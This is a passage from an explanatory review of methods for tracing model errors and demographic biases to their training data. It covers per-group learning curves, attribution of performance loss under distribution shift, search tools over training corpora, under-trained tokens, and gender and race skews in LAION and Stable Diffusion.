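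One recent partial substitute is *FairTree*, which Debelak (2026) adapted from methods for checking exam questions. It searches test data for subgroups in which a model performs differently, then checks whether the model's predictions there are too high or too low on average, or just more scattered. In Debelak's example of automated essay marking, non-native speakers might get consistently low marks or erratic ones. Debelak also calls these two patterns bias and variance, but he computes them from a single trained model. The scatter therefore includes noise and cannot show whether training on more essays by non-native speakers would make their marks less erratic.

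Another approach estimates how uncertain a model is about each group and separates out the uncertainty that more data could reduce. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes research in which a large amount of this reducible uncertainty suggests that a group is under-represented. It also warns that error estimates for small groups vary greatly, so some apparent gaps are due to chance in who was in the test set.

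### A learning curve for each group

An investigator who mainly wants to know whether more data would help can avoid some of these difficulties with a learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples. The analyst trains on 500 rows, then 1,000, then 2,000 and so on, measures each group's error every time, and fits a formula to the results. Chen and colleagues use

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

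where n is the number of examples from the group, α sets the size of the error that data can remove, β sets how quickly it shrinks, and δ is the floor that remains with unlimited data.

Suppose α = 2 and β = 0.5 for both groups, so the removable error is 2/√n.

| | Examples | Removable error | Floor (δ) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Group B | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

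Sample size accounts for 8 of the gap's 10 points (0.10 − 0.02), and the other 2 would remain with unlimited data. Raising group B to 1,600 examples would cut its error from 20% to 15%. Raising it to 10,000 would cut the error only to 12%, so the first 1,200 new examples reduce the error more than the next 8,400.

This formula depends on the number of examples from a group, not on the group's share of the data. If the developer collected four times as much data on everyone, group B would still be under 4% of the total, but the gap would shrink to 6 points (15% for group B against 9% for group A). Deleting all but 400 of group A's examples would balance the data perfectly and reduce the gap to 2 points, but only by raising group A's error to 18% while group B's stayed at 20%.

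The floor combines noise with the model-fit error that more data cannot remove, so the developer cannot tell from the remaining 2 points whether to record new variables or try another model. The floor is also hard to estimate. At 100, 200 and 400 examples, the curve above gives group B error rates of 30.0%, 24.1% and 20.0%. A curve with δ = 0.05, β ≈ 0.37 and α ≈ 1.36 gives 30.0%, 24.4% and 20.0%. The two curves differ by only about a fifth of a point at 200 examples, which a test on a thousand people could not detect, but the first has a floor of 10% and the second a floor of 5%. On the second curve, group B's floor is lower than group A's, and with 10,000 examples group B would have a slightly lower error rate than group A, so sample size would explain the whole gap.

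Real curves do not always have this shape, either. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained many kinds of model on 265 datasets and found that about 14% of learning curves were significantly ill-behaved. In some, the error rose as the data grew, and in others it stayed high and then dropped suddenly. About 3% of curves were ill-behaved for random forests (which average many decision trees) and 5% for logistic regression, the methods used for most of Chen and colleagues' results. For simple neural networks, 28% were.

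Groups usually share a model, so group B's error may also depend on group A's count. In the loan example, the model learns something about women from men's files. *Representation Matters* (2021) therefore fitted curves that used both the group's own count and the total. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried such curves on medical images and online comments and found that small changes in the data produced quite different fits. They used straight lines instead, and for some under-represented groups the line was flat. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) adds that the same estimation error in a shared model can hurt predictions more for one group than another, because the groups have different features. The 8-and-2 split in the example is therefore best treated as a first estimate.

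### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried their approach on three datasets. On the Adult dataset, they trained random forests without the sex column, repeated the training 50 times at each training-set size and held back at least a fifth of the data for testing. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners the model classed as low earners) fell by about 40%.

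The full results are more mixed. Using most of the data, the model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, a gap of 6 points that the fitted curves predict would shrink to about 4 with unlimited data. False positives were more common for men, with the model wrongly classing 11.1% of low-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of low-earning women. The curves predict that this gap would remain about 8 points with unlimited data, so collecting more rows of the same kind would apparently not reduce it.

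Chen and colleagues compared false negatives by occupation to find out where more variables might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% for women and 46% for men. They suggested that "manager" might be too broad a category to predict women's pay, and that finer job titles could reduce the gap.

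The second dataset came from intensive care at a Boston hospital. A logistic regression used notes from the first 48 hours of 25,879 patients' stays to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although there were only 832 of them and White patients made up 71% of the data. The group recorded as "Other" had the highest error and was more than four times as large as the Hispanic group. Death rates do not explain the pattern well, since Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different error rates. However, the Hispanic figure is based on fewer than 90 deaths.

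*FairLLaVA* (2026) reports a similar result for models that produce text from chest X-rays. White patients were the most common group in the data, but none of the baseline models performed best on them. The models almost always performed best on Black patients, who were less than half as common.

In the intensive-care data, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnic group. Chen and colleagues varied the amount of training data and estimated that adding more would not reduce the error rates for these patients. They recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories instead. The decomposition is most useful in cases like this, because counting rows alone would have led the hospital to seek data from more patients.

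The gap in the book review data came closest to being explained by a shortage of examples alone. The task was to predict star ratings from review text, and only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. When Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. They concluded that targeted sampling might eliminate the gap.

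That conclusion is plausible, but the estimates of the floor are less so. The fitted curves gave floors of 0.0011 for men and 0.0013 for women, which would mean that a model with enough reviews could predict star ratings almost perfectly, and reviewers don't use stars consistently enough for that. The experiment is better evidence here than the curves, and it also shows that equal numbers of reviews from men and women can still produce unequal errors.

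### When performance falls after training

A model is often used on different kinds of people from those it was trained on, contrary to what we have assumed so far. An investigator then has to explain why it performs differently in two settings, such as the hospital where it was built and the one that bought it. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for dividing the loss of performance among the things that changed.

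Suppose a bank takes its loan model to a new region.

| | Training region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with high incomes | 50% | 25% |
| Error for high incomes | 5% | 5% |
| Error for low incomes | 15% | 25% |
| Overall error | 10% | 20% |

The mix of applicants has changed, and so has the relation between income and repayment, perhaps because a large local employer closed. If only the mix had changed, the error would have risen from 10% to 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 15% = 12.5%, so the mix would account for 2.5 points and the new relation for the remaining 7.5. But if we change the relation first, the error goes from 10% to 15%, and each change accounts for 5 points. Neither order is more correct, so Zhang and colleagues average over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, which is also the basis of SHAP. Here, the mix accounts for 3.75 points and the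 relation for 6.25.

Nobody has data from a region where only the mix changed, so the method simulates one by reweighting applicants in the training region. Each high-income applicant counts half (25/50), and each low-income applicant counts one and a half times (75/50). This works only if every kind of applicant in the new region also appears in the training region, because reweighting can't add missing kinds of applicants.

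The method also needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Zhang and colleagues show why with a model that predicts Y as a multiple of X. In their first case, X causes Y, as smoking causes lung disease, and X becomes more common. In the second, Y causes X, as flu causes fever, and Y becomes more common. They chose the numbers so that the model's error rises by the same amount in both cases. The rise is due entirely to X in the first case and to Y in the second. Investigators generally cannot tell from observational data which way the arrow points, and if they draw it the wrong way, they will attribute the rise to both X and Y.

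So the user has to know the graph and have data on every variable in it. The method also assumes that the parts of the graph change independently. These are strong assumptions for a hospital or a bank, where some of the most important causes are often missing from the records.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, with many older patients removed, and applied it to the South using a sample of only 250 patients. The Brier score, which measures error in predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 higher in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. When they added older patients to the training data and retrained the model, the loss of performance shrank by 36.6%.

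This is encouraging, though the researchers had planted the age difference and knew what to look for. The two percentages also measure different things. The attribution describes how one fixed model behaves as the patients change, whereas retraining produces a new model, which may use every other feature differently.

An analyst can use the same arithmetic to compare two groups in one hospital. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* describes how Glocker and colleagues resampled their test data to account for differences in age and disease rates between racial groups, which reduced some of the error gaps. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends such adjustments but warns that they can be invalid when the data is unrepresentative, unless the analyst states how people came to be included in the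 data.

### Doing without a causal graph

Later methods try to weaken these assumptions. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) splits a loss of performance into the same two parts as in the bank example, then divides each part among individual variables, without a causal graph. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIFT, a method that looks for subgroups that an average would hide.

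The user of SHIFT first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of accuracy that would matter. The software uses half the data to search for a subgroup that suffered such a loss, and the other half to test whether the loss is real. It does this separately for changes in the mix of people and changes in the relation between features and outcome. If it finds a loss, it tests whether a change in one variable, or a small set of them, would be enough to explain it.

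When a model for predicting hospital readmissions was moved from an academic hospital to one that serves many poor patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup of about 42% of patients. SHIFT flagged the number of earlier emergency visits under both kinds of change. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this count differently. After the researchers corrected this, the test no longer found a significant loss from changes in the mix of patients.

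The statistics narrowed the search to one column out of 27, and people who could inspect the extraction procedure found the fault. SHIFT flags a variable when the data fails to rule it out as an explanation, so a small dataset can leave several variables on the list that didn't cause the gap. Singh and colleagues leave a human expert to decide which flagged variable is the root cause.

In another test, a model for predicting public health insurance lost 13.7% of its accuracy when moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, and SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup and those variables scored 74.8 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 73.0 for retraining it on everything. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the diagnosis led to a better repair.

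The hospital example also shows that the term "changes in the population" can mislead. The patients may have visited emergency rooms just as often as before, and only the recording was different. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) addresses this by adding the software to the causal graph, so that a failed job that fills a column with blanks can count as a cause, just as an influx of younger users can. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests changes in the population and faults in data preparation together, since both can alter the same column. Engineers can already use processing records to trace a faulty column to the program that produced it, but those records do not show how much the fault hurt the model's performance.

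## Comparing counts in the data with what the model produces

Splitting an error gap into its sources usually requires training a model many times. This is practical for a model trained on a table of loan files, but impractical for a language model trained on trillions of words or an image generator trained on billions of captioned pictures. To explain these larger models, researchers mostly count co-occurrences in the training data, such as how often a job title in a caption appears with a woman in the picture. They then measure how strongly the model associates the two, and check whether pairs that co-occur often in the data also have strong associations in the model.

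This comparison is possible only when the developer has released the training data, so almost all the results come from open models that are much weaker than the leading commercial ones.

### Searching trillions of words

Reading the whole corpus for every query would be too slow, so search tools do most of the processing in advance. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced WIMBD, whose two basic functions are counting and search. It counts things across the whole corpus, such as languages, duplicates and personal information. It also finds every document that contains given words, so a user can count the documents that mention both a disease and an ethnic group. For images, *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) recommends clip-retrieval, which looks for the images and captions most similar to a query.

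Infini-gram, a search engine for exact phrases, relies on a sorted list called a suffix array. The text "the cat sat on the mat" has six suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order they are:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

The two occurrences of "the" are now next to each other, in places 5 and 6, so the count is 2. A program can find the first and last match by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Doubling the corpus adds only one step, and searching 4.6 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) takes a little over 40 steps.

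*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) built on this to trace a model's answers back to its training data. It covers all 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. From each position in an answer, it finds the longest run of words that also appears verbatim in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual runs, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open web pages from the training data that used the same wording.

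Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret a match with those pages as the cause of the answer. The model might have learned the same fact from pages that put it differently, which exact matching cannot find. Exact matching can also miss a real source after small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the system on computer code with renamed variables. The system did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match.

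Ordinary prose has the same problem. An article about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", and "Buffalo" may also mean the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by labelling about 400 million mentions of people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including pronouns. More than 97% of the passages its search returned were relevant, compared with as few as 27% for searches based on strings of letters.

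### How often a model has met a fact

Counts have been most successful at predicting factual knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's ability to answer trivia questions depended on how many relevant documents it had trained on (cited in Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025, *Diagnosing our datasets*). Recent work on open models has repeated the finding with more careful counts.

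In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. For each of about 14,000 questions, they searched those pages for the answer, then had another language model check whether each matching page answered the question. The check is needed because some matches are coincidental. For example, when the question is whom a Justin Bieber song is about and the expected answer is Rihanna, a page that mentions her work with Icelandic musicians contains her name but doesn't answer the question. Of 3,610 questions taken from Google searches, 73.9% had a string match and 66.2% had a match that passed the check.

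The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 supporting pages as on those with one to five. One model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the supported Google questions and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. Frequency had no such effect in the smallest models, which had 561 million parameters. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models lack the capacity to memorise facts. The smallest models also answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly, so their accuracy had little room to vary with frequency.

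What is counted also matters. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose both with how often the data mentioned an entity under any name and with how often it used the particular name in the question. The first count predicted accuracy better. Gottesman and colleagues found that models learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly, which a string search could not have shown. They also found that as training goes on, models both learn more of the frequent facts and forget them more, so a total count misses some of what happened during training.

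Jia and colleagues applied the method to abbreviations that doctors use. "AVSS" means "afebrile, vital signs stable". It appears 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes, but only about 12 documents in Dolma, the corpus behind an earlier OLMo, use it in this sense, and none do in two other corpora. Every model they tested got it wrong except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data is not public. Across a larger set of abbreviations, the correlation between counts and accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.66 across models. It rose to between 0.56 and 0.72 when they corrected the counts for documents that used the letters in another sense, such as "CA" for California rather than cancer.

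A hospital could use such counts before buying a model to identify abbreviations the model has probably never learned. Counts from hospital notes would be a poor substitute, because an abbreviation's frequency in those notes had almost no correlation with its frequency in Dolma (0.15).

For disputed claims, the number of documents is less informative than the share that support the claim. Jia and colleagues took 12 debunked medical claims and estimated both. Three of the claims show how far the two measurements can diverge in Dolma:

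| Claim | Documents in support | Share of documents taking a side |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Fluoridated water raises cancer risk | 5,000 | 61% |
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 330 | 66% |

None of the three models with open training data denied the claims about fluoride and magnets, although vaccines look most worrying in the first column. For the two models analysed further, the share predicted false answers better than the number did. This makes sense because the model also learns from documents on the other side. Twelve claims are very few, though, and the answers also depended on how the question was worded, even with the same training data. General-purpose models denied 85% of the claims when asked whether there was any evidence for them, but only 54% when the question took the claim for granted, such as how vaccines cause autism.

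### Tokens that were almost absent from training

At the extreme, a model can fail on a piece of text because that text hardly ever occurred in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) examines how this happens. Before training a language model, developers use a separate program to build its vocabulary of tokens, often from a smaller dataset. A username that is common in that dataset may get its own token. If the username then never appears in the model's training data, the model never learns to use the token. When a prompt contains such a token, as with "SolidGoldMagikarp", the model can produce invented or garbled text.

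The cause is visible in the model's parameters. Each token has a list of numbers, its input embedding. In models that keep separate embeddings for input and output, training adjusts these numbers only when the token occurs in the text, except that a routine called weight decay may shrink them all a little at each step. The embedding of an absent token therefore stays close to its small starting values or drifts towards zero. Its length,

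√(e₁² + e₂² + …),

is a warning sign. Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings and prompted the model to repeat each one. If the model gave the right token a probability below 1%, they counted it as confirmed.

OLMo's open training data made it possible to check the method. The embeddings closely tracked the real counts, from tokens that hardly occurred to the most common ones. Of all 49,575 suitable tokens, 191 failed the repetition test, and 175 of those were among the 993 flagged based on their embeddings.

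Comparing models makes the explanation more convincing. Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, has the same basic vocabulary as OLMo. That vocabulary came from The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. Pythia was also trained on The Pile, but OLMo was trained on other data. In models of similar size, the test confirmed 14 bad tokens in Pythia and more than 170 in OLMo. The two differ in other ways too, but a known mechanism connects a low count to the fault. Most other studies that compare counts with outputs have only a correlation.

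Anyone who can download a model's parameters can also use the embeddings to estimate which tokens were rare in its training data, even if the developer never released that data.

### 200 million labelled people

Studying unfairness this way is harder because researchers have to work out who is in the data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this for a collection of 400 million images and captions from the web in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION distributes links rather than images, and some links no longer worked, so the researchers recovered about 376 million pairs.

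A detection program drew a box around each person it found. Girrbach and colleagues discarded boxes less than 30 pixels across, in which people and software no longer agreed reliably about gender, leaving 199,931,986. They had three vision-language models classify samples of several million boxes and kept mostly those on which all three agreed. They used these to train two smaller classifiers, one for perceived gender and one for perceived race or ethnicity, which then labelled the full set of boxes.

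The gender classifier was right for 97.2% of its test images. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the test images also came mainly from boxes on which all three models had agreed. On two outside datasets it scored 95% and 90%. Two annotators labelled 648 images to check both classifiers. They never labelled someone a woman when the gender classifier had labelled that person a man, or the reverse. The disagreements concerned people who were mostly hidden or who appeared small in the background.

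For race, the classifier's labels agreed with the annotators' labels (average κ = 0.638) about as closely as the two annotators' labels agreed with each other (κ = 0.654). Better software could hardly improve on that, because the annotators often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group. The classifier could not assign a race to more than half of the boxes.

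Girrbach and colleagues then collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of them with its usual share:

Δ = (share among crime captions / usual share) − 1.

| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
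| East Asian | −22% |

ln(1 + Δ) is the PMI of the group and the crime words, and is about 1.12 for Middle Eastern people. The figure for men is not comparable with the figures for small groups, because men were already a majority, so their share could not double.

The association is strong, but the word list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "battery", so the person in the picture could be a police officer, a lawyer or someone holding a phone charger. That may make little difference to a model that learns which words go with which faces, but the table does not measure the share of people whom captions call criminals.

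### What the straight line explains

The main result concerns gender. To measure the data, Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each remaining word, they found the images showing only women or only men and calculated the share showing women.

They then measured two kinds of model. CLIP makes embeddings of both images and words, so that a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog". For each word c, they calculated

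d(c) = (average similarity of c to images of women − average similarity of c to images of men) / standard deviation.

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from a text prompt. The researchers gave it prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", collected up to 100 usable images per word, and calculated the share of women in them. They then plotted the skew in the training data against the skew in the model's images and fitted a straight line to the points.

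The quality of the fit is given by

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the model's skew for word i, ŷᵢ is the line's prediction and ȳ is the average over all words. If the line predicts perfectly, R² is 1. If it does no better than guessing the average every time, R² is 0. For CLIP, it was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photographs they used for the test, and for two versions of Stable Diffusion it was 0.64 and 0.63. They summarise this by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in these models.

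That sentence is easy to misunderstand. R² concerns differences between words, and it does not measure how large the model's skew is. Suppose the data contains three jobs, and three models generate pictures of them:

| Share of women | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Model A | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Model C | 5% | 15% | 25% |

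Model A copies the data, model B doubles its skew, and model C draws mostly men for every job. Plotting each model's output against the data gives a perfectly straight line, so R² is 1 for all three. An R² of 0.64 is therefore compatible with a model that copies its data and with one that makes the skew much worse. We also can't conclude that balancing the data would remove 64% of the skew, because nobody changed the data and retrained the model.

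The remaining 30–40% is just as easy to over-interpret, because some of it must be measurement error. With 100 generated images and a true share of 50%, the measured share will typically be off by about five points through chance alone, and the classifiers make mistakes as well. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the 30–40% to more complicated effects of the data or to amplification by the model, which may be right for part of it. For example, they point out that a word can pick up a skew from other words it often appears with. The shape of the relation does not account for much, since fitting curves instead of straight lines improved R² by only one to three points.

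R² also depends on the list of words. A list full of jobs that are nearly all male or nearly all female varies more in gender balance than a list of balanced jobs, which tends to raise R². The fit was worse for a second list of more general words, many of them adjectives that often describe things other than people.

The result for Stable Diffusion is also harder to interpret because the model learned from parts of LAION-5B, a later and much larger collection than the LAION-400M dataset used to train the CLIP models. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two collections to have similar distributions, which is reasonable because both came from the web. If they differ, the fit to Stable Diffusion's real training data might be better than 0.64. But the fit also shows that a good prediction can establish little about the source of a model's behaviour. Counts from LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's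 outputs about as well as those of the CLIP models, even though only the CLIP models trained on that dataset. Counts from any large sample of the English-language web might do the same.

Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race, but it was inconclusive because too few of the images captioned with a given word showed a person who was not White. If a word appears in 100 captions, a group that appears in 2% of images would be expected only twice, which is too few to tell a real association from chance. The uncertain race labels make this worse. The result does not show that race skews in the data have no effect on the model, and they suggest studying this with rebalanced data.

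### The bias amplification paradox

Bias amplification occurs when a model's outputs are more skewed than its training data, so detecting it requires comparing the actual percentages. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared them for 62 occupations in an early version of Stable Diffusion. They thought it odd that a model that learns to fit its data would exaggerate the skew in that data.

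They first did what earlier researchers had done. They sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned an occupation and calculated the share of women, T. They then generated 500 images for each of four simple prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and calculated the share of women again, G. Amplification is the change in distance from an even split:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

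In the paper's example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. Over all occupations and prompts, A averaged 12.57 points.

More than half of the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts deliberately did not. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the sample, 68% of the images of female mechanics had a caption that specified gender, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics. For engineers, women appeared in 40% of the images whose captions specified gender and 10% of the rest. If the two kinds of caption are equally common, the average is the 25% in the first comparison. A prompt that omits gender resembles a caption that omits it, and for those captions the training data and the model's output both have 10% women,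 so this comparison shows no amplification.

Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. A caption with the word "president" might be about the head of a basketball team or a business association, but the model, given only "president", tended to draw a leader of the United States. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the captions worded most like the prompts.

| What they compared | Average amplification, in points |
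|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that do not state gender | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The first four rows use the same model and generated pictures, and differ only in which training images were chosen. Changing that choice reduced the reported effect by about two thirds.

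The last row is less impressive than it looks. When a caption states gender, as in "female mechanic", the model is following instructions when it draws a woman, and its images matched the training images in about 98% of such cases. For captions that did not state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. The amplification that remained after the matching also depended a lot on the prompt. With similar captions that did not state gender, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" someone. Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the difference. Part of it may come from CLIP, the component Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts, because CLIP had its own training data, which is not public.

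The first comparison still measures a real gap in what users see. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer gets a woman only one time in ten, although a quarter of the engineers in the training images are women. The matched comparison shows that the model mostly doesn't exaggerate what it learned about prompts of this kind. The gap therefore probably comes from the way people write captions rather than from the training process, so Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to look more like what users type.

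### Diseases in text, in models and in people

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared how often text mentions a disease near a demographic group, how strongly a model associates the two, and how common the disease actually is in that group. They counted how often 89 diseases appeared in The Pile near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. To measure the model's associations, they filled each group into sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America" and ranked the groups by the probability the model gave each sentence. They tested Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on The Pile.

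The paper's introduction states that the models' scores align with the differences in the data, but the results show a weaker match. For race, the paper describes the agreement on the top-ranked group as "generally poor". White people were the most frequent group in the text for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models often put Black people first. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, though in the text that place usually belonged to Indigenous people. Pacific Islanders came last in both. For gender, the larger models followed the data less closely than the smaller ones. The match also didn't improve for diseases that the text mentioned more often, though one would expect it to if it worked the way factual knowledge does.

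Poor counting may be part of the reason. The word "white" also occurs in "white blood cells", which is a serious problem in medical text. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tried software that could tell the two uses apart, but it was too slow to run on the whole corpus.

The models' rankings matched real prevalence even less well, with almost no correlation for the 15 diseases that had usable official figures, and no later model tested did much better. The paper concludes that the models lack grounding in medical reality. That may be true, but the comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the official figures are rates within each group, while the test sentence is about who most patients are. Suppose a disease affects 10% of 600,000 White people and 15% of 10,000 Indigenous people. The Indigenous rate is higher, but there are 60,000 White patients and only 1,500 Indigenous ones, so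 a model is right to rate "patients are usually White" as more likely. A perfectly informed model could therefore score badly, at least on sentences like that one.

A model can also be closer to reality than the text. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared mentions of diseases in a text corpus with GPT-4's estimates and with real prevalence. Hispanic people were badly underrepresented in the corpus's mentions of tuberculosis compared with both the real figure and GPT-4's estimate. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, so the corpus was a stand-in for it. Still, a model might get the answer right from a few documents that state the actual rates, and a count of which words appear near each other gives those documents no extra weight.

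*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on different corpora, testing whether a patient's demographic details affected how readily they prescribed opioids. Models trained on a large healthcare corpus prescribed too readily for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and too rarely for elderly ones. Models trained on general web text showed a different pattern. The patterns also varied with the type of model, often unpredictably, so counts from the corpus would probably not have been enough to predict them.

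## When a pattern in the data counts as a cause

Girrbach and colleagues found that counts from LAION-400M predict which words image models associate with women, but a good prediction leaves open whether the data produced the association. To get from "the data is skewed" to "the skew caused the fault", an investigator has to defend five premises:

1. The skew is real, and the measurement of it is valid.
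2. The fault varies with the skew.
3. Changing the skew alone changes the fault.
4. This holds for the model in question, and not only for a retrained stand-in.
5. No other change would explain the fault as well.

Counting can support the claims that a skew in the training data is real and that a fault varies with it. The other claims need an experiment, or assumptions strong enough to replace one.

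### What counting can support

People usually object to a measured skew by saying that the labels or group names are wrong, and auditing a sample of the data will often settle that. They less often check whether the fault itself is real. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 90% of men and 90% of women, but the hospital's records are wrong for 2% of the men and 10% of the women in the test set. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the model will agree with the records for 88.4% of men and 82% of women. Errors in the test records create this 6.4-point gap, but an investigator who took it for a fault in the model would search the training data for its cause.

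A correlation between a skew in the training data and a fault in the model is evidence that the skew caused the fault, but it may be a coincidence, especially if the comparison covers only a few groups. A skew can also cause a fault without a correlation. In the intensive-care data that Chen and colleagues studied, Hispanic patients were few and had the lowest error rate, but their small number may still have raised that rate. Their cases may have been easier to predict, and more examples might have lowered the error further. Similarly, if women appear in 10% of the images for every occupation, their share can't explain any difference between occupations, but it may be why the model draws so few women.

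### Confounding

The main obstacle to reading a correlation as a cause is confounding, in which something else affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to address confounding without retraining models on altered data. They asked whether a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" has learned the fact or just picks a place that often appears near his name.

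In one causal graph of how a model learns facts, a fact about the world, such as Paris being the capital of France, leads people to mention the two names together and to write sentences that state the fact. Those sentences make up the dataset that shapes the model, and the model and the wording of the question together produce the prediction. If the model does better on facts that its training data stated in the exact words of the question, it may have memorised those sentences. But names that often appear together are also more likely to appear together in that exact wording, so the number of co-occurrences is a confounder.

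An invented test of 200 facts shows how much difference this can make:

| | Exact sentence in the data | Exact sentence not in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Names that often co-occur | 48 of 80 correct (60%) | 11 of 20 correct (55%) |
| Names that rarely co-occur | 4 of 20 correct (20%) | 12 of 80 correct (15%) |
| All facts | 52 of 100 correct (52%) | 23 of 100 correct (23%) |

The bottom row suggests that having the exact sentence in the data raises accuracy by 29 points, but among names that co-occur equally often, the difference is only 5. The standard correction, called backdoor adjustment, is

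P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z),

where Z is the confounder and do(X) means that somebody sets X instead of merely observing it. Half of the facts are in each row, so the adjusted accuracy is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% with the sentence and 35% without it. The other 24 points come from confounding.

Elazar and colleagues applied this formula to 32 models whose training text they could search. To isolate the effect of co-occurrence, they took the name that appeared most often with each subject and compared it to the runner-up in the same sentence. They also included sentences for which the most frequent name was probably wrong. For example, "Safari is a product of" should lead to Apple, but "Safari was sold to" should not. For BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, being the most frequent name raised a name's chance of being the model's answer by 18.5 percentage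 points, while having the exact sentence in the data raised it by only 3.0. In untrained models with random parameters, the co-occurrence effect was within half a point of zero, as expected.

These are averages, and the effects varied widely by type of question and by model. Across 25 versions of BERT, the co-occurrence effect was about 58 points for questions about capitals and almost zero for occupations. The researchers also trained their own version of RoBERTa, a similar model, which relied much less on co-occurrence (5.8 points) and more on which names usually completed the sentence (16.6 points).

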